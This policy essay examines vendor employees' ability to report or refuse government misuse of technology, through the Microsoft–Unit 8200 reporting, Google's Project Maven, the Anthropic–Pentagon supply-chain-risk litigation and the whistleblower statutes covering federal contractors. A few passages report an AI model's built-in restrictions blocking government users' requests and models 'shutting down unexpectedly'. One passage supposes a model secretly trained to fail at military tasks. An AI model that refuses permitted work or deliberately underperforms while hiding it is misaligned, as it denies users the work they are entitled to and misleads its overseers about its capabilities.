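The sources in the Microsoft case are mostly anonymous. In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* drew on files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry. A month later, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) added internal company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials and company employees. It found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate communications it had gathered through mass surveillance.

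Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that the company did not name the outside firm, publish its report or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

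On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. They did not establish how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

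The evidence about the data's purpose came from the Israeli side. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Another said managers at Microsoft's subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but that it was easy to guess when a customer ran out of space for audio files. Microsoft said it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians on its services and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which is difficult to reconcile with what the company found a few weeks later.

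Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the article appeared, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli ministry. He said the investigators had never opened the customer's data and had relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records. They found evidence that supported "elements" of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands.

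The first review also examined documents and interviewed dozens of employees, but found none of this, although some of the evidence was presumably already in the company's files in May. Unlike in May, the reviewers in August had a named military unit, a type of data and a country to search. Smith credited *The Guardian*'s sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not get because of its customer privacy promises. The leaked documents showed how much data there was, and the intelligence officers knew what it was for.

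*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), attributes Microsoft's decision to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to criticism or whistleblowing by staff. IHRB is right that no internal complaint is known to have led to the decision. But the journalists had Microsoft sources and documents, so some insiders evidently did blow the whistle, even if only to reporters.

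Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises to make closer checks before it signs national security contracts and to review how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It also describes a new channel for staff to report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objects that nobody examined the stored data and that the report omits the departures of staff from Microsoft Israel. IHRB says those who left included the subsidiary's general manager and senior people in its governance department. The surveillance may have continued elsewhere, since Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

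None of the known sources has described being punished, which is unsurprising because they remain anonymous to the public. The employees who lost their jobs had protested openly. Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr in October 2024 after he helped to organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. It dismissed four more employees in August 2025. Dawn reported that two of them, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, had joined a sit-in at the president's office, and that the other two, Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, had camped at the headquarters with other protesters. Police arrested seven people at the sit-in, including Hattle and Fameli, and CTech identified the other five as former employees and outside activists.

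Microsoft said it dismissed the five employees for serious breaches of company policy and, in the case of the sit-in, a break-in at executive offices. The dismissals were for protest, and there is no public evidence that any of the five had leaked documents. Even so, a colleague with access to the storage records would have seen that people who challenged the contract under their own names lost their jobs. The protests also had some effect, because Microsoft gave employees' concerns as one reason for its first review.

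### Press, courts and former staff

| | Klein, AT&T | Roll, Fujitsu | Unnamed sources, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Network technician | Software support engineer | Microsoft staff (posts unknown) and Israeli intelligence personnel |
| What they could see | Splitters, wiring documents, the locked door | Faults, branch data, remote changes to accounts | Company documents and storage volumes; on the Israeli side, the purpose |
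| First public outlet | A lawsuit and newspapers | Television | Newspapers and magazines |
| Employment when they spoke | Retired | Left 11 years earlier | Unknown |
| Known cost to them | No dismissal or prosecution | No dismissal | Unknown |
| Time until something changed | Six months to a first court ruling; immunity for the companies after two and a half years | Four years to the judgment, nearly six to the first large group of overturned convictions | 50 days from the August article, eight months from the first |
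| What else it took | Other leaks, EFF's lawyers, a technical expert | 555 claimants, experts, Fujitsu's own records | Sources on both sides, reporters, a law firm |

None of these disclosures began with a report to a public watchdog that then investigated and fixed the problem. Klein came closest to trying when he wrote to Congress. The press publicised each allegation, but it took somebody with access to the organisation's records to confirm it. For Roll that was a court, which could order the Post Office to produce documents and make witnesses answer questions. Klein's case also reached a court, but state secrecy and then the immunity law kept the judges from deciding it. Microsoft investigated itself, which was much quicker but let the company choose the investigators, limit their search and decide how much to publish.

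Klein and Roll were safer speaking after they had left their firms, but waiting that long matters more with AI than it did in their cases. Fujitsu had already replaced the version of Horizon that Roll knew when he described it in 2015, but its technical records survived, so experts could check his account. A government AI system may leave less evidence. The State Department replaced the model behind its chatbot within weeks, and under some retention terms the old prompts may be deleted within a month. If an engineer waits eleven years to describe a government AI system, nobody may be able to run the model any more, and there may be no logs left to support the account.

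All three disclosures also concerned lasting features of a system. Klein exposed a connection between two rooms, Roll exposed a technical power over other people's accounts, and the Microsoft documents showed an unusual quantity of stored data. The people who maintained these systems could see such features without anyone explaining an order to them. None of the vendor staff is known to have witnessed an official give an unlawful instruction. These cases suggest that vendor staff are better placed to reveal that a government has built the means for abuse than to catch a particular abusive decision, which career officials could often see.

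### The witnesses who said nothing

Other people at AT&T besides Klein knew something. His account mentions the colleague who showed him the splitters, the technician who listed the other cities, and a specialist with a clearance who carried the keys to several secret rooms. Roll had colleagues on his support team with the same access. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200. The public has heard of these people only because someone else talked or, in Fujitsu's case, because an inquiry later questioned some of them under oath.

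We know of these cases only because someone talked, so the three known disclosures cannot show how often vendor staff speak up when they see misuse. That would require a count of those who saw something similar and kept quiet, and none exists. Their reasons would also matter. Some may have been afraid, as Klein was at first, while others may have trusted their employer, thought the work was lawful or not understood what they were looking at.

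Some cases may also be missing because internal reporting worked. An engineer might tell a manager that an agency is misusing a system, and the manager might persuade the agency to stop. That success would probably never reach a newspaper, so the famous cases are weighted towards firms where internal reporting failed or nobody tried it. Three cases also can't establish whether better legal protection would have brought people forward sooner. A law against reprisal might have eased Klein's fear of losing his job, but he was also afraid because he believed the secret had been approved at the top of the government.

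## Can vendor staff refuse to help, and should they have that power?

Career officials can also block misconduct by refusing to take part in it, as when a claims examiner won't sign an unlawful rejection. A vendor's engineer rarely has that chance, because once an agency has the software, it can reject a thousand claims without asking the firm for anything. Vendor staff therefore mostly have to refuse earlier, while the firm is building the system, negotiating the contract or deciding whether to renew it.

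### Ways for a vendor's staff to refuse

An engineer can decline a task, but American employers can dismiss most private employees for almost any reason. The main exception is that courts in many states let people sue if they were dismissed for refusing to break the law. California's Supreme Court allowed such a suit in 1980 by Gordon Tameny, who said an oil company had dismissed him because he would not help to fix petrol prices. A bill before Congress would protect contractor employees who refuse unlawful orders. An engineer who objects to a lawful weapon has no such protection, and a manager can usually give the work to a colleague.

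A group is harder to replace than one person. In 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud business refused to build an "air gap", which isolates computers from other networks and which Google needed for sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the work. The refusal was similar to an official deliberately delaying an order, and it probably succeeded because Google could not quickly find other people with the same skills. Petitions are easier to join, but signing one does not by itself stop the work. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but protests about how a customer uses the product fit that protection poorly.

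Any employee can resign. A resignation may embarrass the firm and deprive it of scarce knowledge, but the agency keeps its system and the person who leaves can no longer see what happens to it. If the employees who worry most about misuse leave, the firm also has fewer people inclined to report it.

Unlike officials in the past, developer staff can train a model to decline certain requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports a court's observation that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. The model declines when the request is made, but the people who trained it made that choice long before, without knowing who would ask or why.

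### Google and Project Maven

The best-known refusal by vendor staff concerned Project Maven, which the Defense Department set up in 2017 to identify objects in drone video using machine learning. Google worked on it as a subcontractor. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be in the business of war, and the number of signatures later reached about 4,000. They wanted him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

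On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out, among other uses, weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said the company would still work with the military in other areas.

The employees got most of what they asked of Google, but they did not stop Project Maven. Other firms, including Palantir, took over the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to propose targets in Iran. Google's own ban lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company replaced its list of forbidden uses with broader language about human oversight, international law and human rights. By the spring of 2026 it had signed its classified deal with the Pentagon over the objections of more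 than 600 employees.

Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A sit-in disrupts an office more than a letter does, so the two cases are not fully comparable. Still, Google's staff in 2018 had no legal right to a say in the company's contracts. They had influence because managers were willing to listen, and lost much of it when managers changed their minds.

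### Anthropic's two limits

A company can also refuse through its contract terms, which bind the whole firm and don't depend on one engineer's courage. Anthropic relied on such terms in its dispute with the Defense Department. The department had used Claude since 2024 and had no complaint on record that the company was a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

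That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's shared AI platform. According to undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

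Emergencies were the most awkward issue for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said the company's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that officials would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander would understandably not want to call a supplier during a fight.

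In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked about a military operation, and Michael later held the question against the company. News reports connected the question to the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the operation's legality or morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection before the department took any action.

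### The deadline and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel firms to supply goods for national defence. The second threat implied that the government needed the same company the first would exclude as a security risk.

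Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. But he said it "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even on unrelated work.

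Agencies complied quickly. The Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security were among those that cut off Claude or moved to do so, and one contractor replaced it with a rival model in its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

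Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it took its case to the press, and again when its leadership questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter designating it a supply chain risk the same day.

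### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), he made a separate designation under each law. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the newer one refers to "any person".

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
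|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the department, by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
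| Anthropic's chance to respond | None before the measures | Prompt notice and a fair chance |
| Risk from Claude | No evidence that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model | "Ample support" for a national security risk |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had to decide how much freedom the government has as a customer. Courts usually let the government manage its contracts much as an employer manages staff, and weigh its need for efficiency against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and had tried to make a public example of Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test. In her view, the department could choose another vendor but could not use "sweeping penalties" against a critic. Her ruling also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

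The government was still pursuing Anthropic's products while it called the company a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model, according to news reports Lin cited. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation during the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also asked whether Anthropic could affect a model after delivering it (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried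 that the model was unpredictable whatever the company did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, however, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Henderson dissented. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Lin had rejected a different risk, that Anthropic could access and disable an installed model, which it can't. A model can still decline a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, so the majority's worry is more reasonable than the department's original claim about a back door. However, the department could look for such refusals when it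 tests a model.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's words describe different threats. Even Lawfare, whose early analysis found serious legal problems with the designation, granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some concerns about the vendor's reliability.

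On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its procurements, while Lin's ruling removes the ban on civilian agencies using Claude.

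### Staff at rival companies

In late February, hundreds of employees at Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI took its side, signing an open letter that asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The signers argued that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March and said that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation than they got.

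Others filed court briefs. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies warned in a joint brief that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could cause catastrophic harm. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in Washington, in their personal capacities. Former military leaders and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists one brief supporting the department.

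These employees were giving an opinion as experts, in a public document, about a dispute already in the news, which is much safer than disclosing what a customer does in secret. None of them was reporting misconduct or claimed to have seen the department misuse a model. Their brief also helped the court, since Lin cited it as evidence that the measures would deter other people from speaking.

### Punishing one supplier and hiring another

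The refusal hurt Anthropic badly and had little visible effect on what the government could do. OpenAI filled the gap in February, and other suppliers had followed by May. The department was still using Claude, through Maven Smart System, when the strikes on Iran began a day after the ban.

The dispute may have influenced the terms OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's red lines resemble Anthropic's two limits, and it tightened its red line on surveillance after days of public argument. It is hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have sought anyway. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater", but he had reason to be critical because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

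Hegseth's original order also threatened other firms, but government lawyers narrowed it in court. They said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing its software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That reduced the practical damage but left suppliers unsure what would provoke the next designation. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the September ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

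The department's response to the executive's question should particularly worry potential whistleblowers. A vendor employee who suspects misuse will normally start by asking a colleague or a partner firm what the customer is doing. The department treated such a question as evidence of hostility and cited it in a decision that could have cost the company billions. A cautious firm might now tell its staff not to ask. The department could reply that it needs suppliers it can trust during a military operation, but it could have met that need by asking Anthropic what the executive meant, and Amodei had already said there was no objection.

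### The argument over legitimacy

Hegseth put the democratic objection bluntly on 27 February when he said the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Katsas made the same point more soberly, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The objection applies to engineers as much as to executives. Unlike a president, an engineer who obstructs a policy that voters support cannot be voted out.

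Vendor staff also work for companies with commercial interests. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own publicity, and a reputation for caution may be worth money to a firm preparing to go public. But in this dispute the larger financial incentive was to comply. Anthropic risked billions by refusing, while the companies that accepted the department's terms won contracts. Commercial motives therefore give at least as much reason to distrust a vendor that stays silent as one that objects.

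Partial facts are a more serious problem, because a log may not include the legal authority for a search. If an engineer disables a search that has a warrant, a lawful investigation fails, and secrecy may keep the engineer from ever learning about the mistake. An official on the same case is more likely to know about the warrant, or know whom to ask.

Defenders of the role can answer that nobody elected the claims examiner or Teresa Chambers either, yet Congress chose to protect such officials when they report misconduct. If elected legislators give vendor staff a similar right, those who use it are following a democratic decision. This reply is convincing for reporting but weaker for refusal, because an official who refuses an order remains under an oath and a public disciplinary system, while an engineer answers mainly to an employer.

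A second defence is that nobody should have to help the government break the law. That covers an engineer who refuses to build an illegal wiretap, but it doesn't cover everything Anthropic refused, since the department asked only for uses it considered lawful. Anthropic's position on weapons rested largely on what it knew about its own product, and any manufacturer may say that a product is unsafe for a certain job. Its position on surveillance rested partly on the belief that the law was out of date. Updating the law is Congress's task, and a company that puts its preferred rule into a contract is making a more political choice than one that says its product is unsafe.

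Private firms may usually refuse to sell to the government, because they have no general duty to do so. Congress has already provided a way to override a refusal when the government cannot do without a product, through the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but didn't. It is uncertain whether the Act could force a company to change how its model behaves. If he had used it, a court could have decided that question openly, and the government would have had to explain why it needed the two forbidden uses.

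### Refusing compared with reporting

The democratic objection applies more strongly to refusal than to reporting. An engineer who reports a suspected abuse leaves the decision to someone else. The report can be incomplete because an investigation is meant to find the missing facts. For example, an inspector general can find a warrant that the engineer could not see and close the case, and the agency can keep working in the meantime. An engineer who refuses to help has already made the decision, and if they lacked some of the facts, lawful work may stop by mistake.

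How people refuse also matters. Anthropic stated its limits openly before signing a new contract and offered to help its customer leave. Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors, so it is hard to call this a veto. The proposed telephone call for an exception is more troubling, because a commander might not have time to find another supplier. Secretly training a model to fail at certain military tasks would be worse than either, because elected leaders would not know that anyone had refused. It would also fail as a check on misconduct, because the public would never hear what the engineers had objected to. The government's lawyers raised the possibility that Anthropic could secretly train a model this way, but they identified no evidence that it had done so or planned to.

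Refusal is easiest to justify when another supplier can take over the work, but then it prevents very little. If only one company could provide a system, its refusal might stop an abuse, but its staff would also have a power over the government that no voter had given them.

Reporting also has weaknesses. Nobody can reverse an engineer's decision to give a secret document to a newspaper, so that kind of disclosure is more like a refusal. A report also achieves nothing if the people who receive it cannot act. The appeals court deferred to Hegseth on how to balance the risks, and Warren complained that Congress had not seen the details of the department's contracts. Employees who conclude that nobody will listen may decide that refusing is their only option. This is a much better argument for giving them someone competent to report to than for letting them settle the matter themselves.

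An engineer who receives a plainly unlawful order can both refuse it and report it. For example, someone told to delete the logs of an illegal search can refuse and report the order, so that the evidence survives and a court can decide who was right.

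## What protects a federal contractor's employee who reports?

An engineer who works for a contractor cannot use the Whistleblower Protection Act, but Congress has passed two narrower laws that protect contractors' employees. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code forbids firms with federal contracts from punishing employees for certain reports. Congress enacted it in January 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in December 2016, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016). Section 4701 of title 10 sets the same rule for firms that work for the Defense Department or NASA. Both laws include important parts of the protection that federal officials have, including the right to report a "substantial and specific danger". But they cover reports to fewer recipients, and they leave the first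 decision on a reprisal to the agency whose contract is in question.

### Who may report, and about what

The general law covers employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors, and the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* (2023) has the same list for defence work. The U.S. House of Representatives explained in a 2016 report that a personal services contract creates an employer-employee relationship between the government and the contractor's staff. PolicyRisk's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2026), a copy of the section updated in April, still lists the same groups and reportable subjects.

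The wording does not require the employee to work on the government contract. A safety researcher who has never seen a federal customer's data is an employee of a contractor if the employer holds a government contract. The employer's corporate structure may complicate this. OpenAI signed its 2025 agreement with the Defense Department through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and a researcher on the parent company's payroll might have to argue that the parent also counts as a contractor.

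Staff are in a weaker position when their company's model reaches the agency through another firm. Anthropic, for example, supplied Claude Gov through its partners' platforms. Because the general law does not define "subcontractor", the protection of Anthropic's staff could depend on whether its agreements with those partners were subcontracts or ordinary product licences. The law's wording also leaves out a self-employed tester hired by an integrator for three months, because the tester is not the integrator's employee.

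State systems raise a similar problem. States run unemployment insurance partly on federal grants, so a state agency may be a grantee, but a software firm it hires is not obviously a subgrantee, even if federal money pays the firm's bill. Employees of a firm like the one that built Michigan's fraud detector would need to check how the state paid for the work before relying on the federal law.

The employee may report any of five subjects, three of which must relate to a federal contract or grant. The table gives invented examples.

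| Subject | Must it relate to a federal contract or grant? | Example with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Gross mismanagement of a contract or grant | Yes | An agency keeps extending a contract for a fraud detector that has failed every test |
| Gross waste of federal funds | No, but the money must be federal | An agency buys 50,000 chatbot licences and uses 300 |
| Abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant | Yes | An official makes the integrator hire a relative as its tester |
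| Violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant | Yes | A vendor illegally trains its commercial model on claimants' medical files |
| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No | A hospital's triage model keeps sending heart attack patients home |

The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these things, the same test that applies to officials. The defence law has a parallel list for Defense Department and NASA contracts and money.

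### The permitted recipients

A report on the right subject is protected only if it goes to a permitted recipient. U.S. Code lists seven:

- a member of Congress, or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office (GAO)
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract or grant at the relevant agency
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
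- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the contractor, subcontractor or grantee who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

The law's list of permitted recipients does not include the press, digital rights groups, independent AI evaluators, or the Office of Special Counsel, which receives officials' disclosures. Teresa Chambers, an official, warned a newspaper about thin police patrols and eventually won back her job, but a contractor employee who gave the same interview would have no protection under this law. Mark Klein wrote to Congress, gave the court a sworn statement, and went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and newspapers. If he had still worked at AT&T, and the customer had not been an intelligence agency, only the letters and the statement would have gone to permitted recipients.

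The law can protect reports made inside the firm, but its wording favours reports to someone responsible for investigating misconduct, such as a compliance officer, over reports to a coworker. A team leader who only assigns programming tasks may not have that responsibility, and a colleague at a partner firm is even less likely to qualify. The law might not have protected an employee who, like the Anthropic executive, asked a software vendor about a military operation. It is safer to report the concern in writing to someone whose job description includes handling misconduct, and to keep a lawful record of the date.

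Agencies must make sure contractors tell their employees about these rights in writing, in the main language of the workforce. Neither law gives anyone a new right to disclose classified information.

### Proving that the report led to the dismissal

Suppose an engineer at an integrator tells an inspector general that the firm has hidden a fraud detector's error rate. The engineer's manager learns of the report, and three weeks later the firm dismisses the engineer for poor teamwork. The engineer's case then follows the same two-step burden of proof that applies to federal employees under section 1221(e) of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

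The engineer first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main one. Evidence that the manager knew of the report and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The firm then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. This rule is more generous to employees than many employment laws, which require them to prove that the employer would not have acted but for the complaint.

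Employers in government AI work can give plausible reasons other than retaliation for dismissing someone who reported a problem. Agencies replaced Claude within weeks of the president's order, and a firm that has just lost a contract has a reason to cut staff. An engineer who reported a problem the month before would have to find out whether the firm kept colleagues who did the same work and said nothing. The firm holds most of that evidence, which is why the employer's burden of proof matters so much.

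If the engineer wins, the agency can order the firm to reverse the punishment, reinstate the engineer with back pay and other damages, or pay the costs of bringing the complaint, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses.

### From dismissal to court

The table gives example dates for the procedure's deadlines, assuming that a firm dismisses an engineer on 4 January 2027 and the engineer complains on 1 February.

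| Step | Limit in the law | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to complain to the inspector general | Three years after the reprisal | 4 January 2030 |
| Inspector general reports or rejects the complaint | 180 days after receiving it | 31 July 2027 |
| Agency head grants or denies relief | 30 days after receiving the report | 30 August 2027, if the report arrives on the last day |
| Engineer may sue if there is still no order | 210 days after the complaint | After 30 August 2027 |
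| Last day to sue | Two years after the right to sue arises | 30 August 2029 |
| Inspector general's deadline with the longest extension | Up to 180 more days, if the engineer agrees | 27 January 2028 |
| Right to sue after that extension | 30 days after the extension ends | 26 February 2028 |

If the agency head denies relief earlier, the engineer can sue earlier. An engineer who waits until the last day at every stage could sue in August 2032, more than five and a half years after the dismissal. By then the agency would probably have replaced the model several times.

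An official can take a reprisal case to the Merit Systems Protection Board after 120 days, three months sooner than the engineer can reach a judge. The contractor law also has no equivalent of the Special Counsel's power to seek a hold on a dismissal. The engineer may therefore spend seven months without pay before a judge can look at the case, or longer if they agree to an extension.

The contractor employee is better off than an official in one respect, because a federal court considers the case afresh, without having to defer to the agency, and either side can ask for a jury. Officials' cases go to the board, which has no juries. Liz Oyer, the dismissed pardon attorney, called it a dead end. However, the firm may show the jury an inspector general's finding or an agency head's denial, so an unfavourable decision at the agency can still hurt the engineer in court.

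AI companies may delete evidence before the deadlines pass. Under standard commercial terms in 2025, OpenAI could delete a customer's prompts after 30 days. An inspector general who took the full 180 days to request logs would find five months of them gone. The engineer should therefore ask in the first report for specific records to be preserved. Copying the logs to a personal computer is riskier, because a firm can say it dismissed the engineer for taking confidential data.

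GAO found in 2018 that NASA was missing the 30-day limit for decisions by the head of the agency. A year earlier, it had reviewed how the large departments carried out the pilot law and called for improvements. A low number of successful complaints could mean that firms rarely punish people for reporting, that investigators miss the cases, or that employees who expect to lose never complain. Representative Glenn Grothman gave some support to the last explanation in the House debate on a new contractor bill in November 2026. He said the housing department's inspector general had found that gaps in protection discouraged contractors from coming forward, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

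### When the tool works as the contract requires

These laws are part of the rules on government purchasing, and they work best when somebody has cheated or mismanaged a purchase. They are harder to apply when the agency misuses what it bought. Suppose a contractor builds a tool that finds stolen cars by their number plates. The tool passes its tests, and the agency pays the agreed price. An official then uses it to follow a journalist's car, and one of the contractor's engineers sees the searches in the log.

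The contractor has not mismanaged anything, and the searches waste almost no money. The danger standard covers health and safety, so a loss of privacy would probably not qualify unless someone was likely to get hurt. The engineer would have to rely on a violation of law or an abuse of authority. The U.S. Code defines abuse of authority as an arbitrary use of power that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or the successful performance of a contract. Following a journalist fits the first half of that definition, but the law also requires the abuse to relate to a federal contract or grant.

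A court could read that requirement broadly. The agency got the tool through a contract, and the firm may still be running it under that contract, so the misuse relates to the contract in an ordinary sense. A stricter judge could say that Congress meant only offences in how the government awards and carries out contracts, and that an official who misuses a purchased tool has broken only the privacy laws. An official who reported the same searches would not need to show a link to a contract, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a violation of any law.

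The contract's terms may help the engineer. OpenAI's published terms forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, so a forbidden search would also breach the contract, which makes its connection to the contract much easier to argue. Even the "any lawful use" wording that Hegseth ordered might help, because the firm would not have agreed to support an unlawful use. This gives vendors a good practical reason to write limits on use into their contracts, even if they can't enforce those limits technically. The terms help only if the engineer has read them, and the government has kept important parts of these contracts secret.

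Some of the largest AI deals may also fall outside these laws. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was an "other transaction", a type of agreement that Congress allows for prototypes and that is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. The reprisal laws refer to contracts and grants. A dismissed employee could argue that "contract" includes any binding agreement, but the firm would have a serious argument that it doesn't. A company could remove the doubt by promising its staff the same protection in their employment contracts.

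### Reprisal on an official's orders

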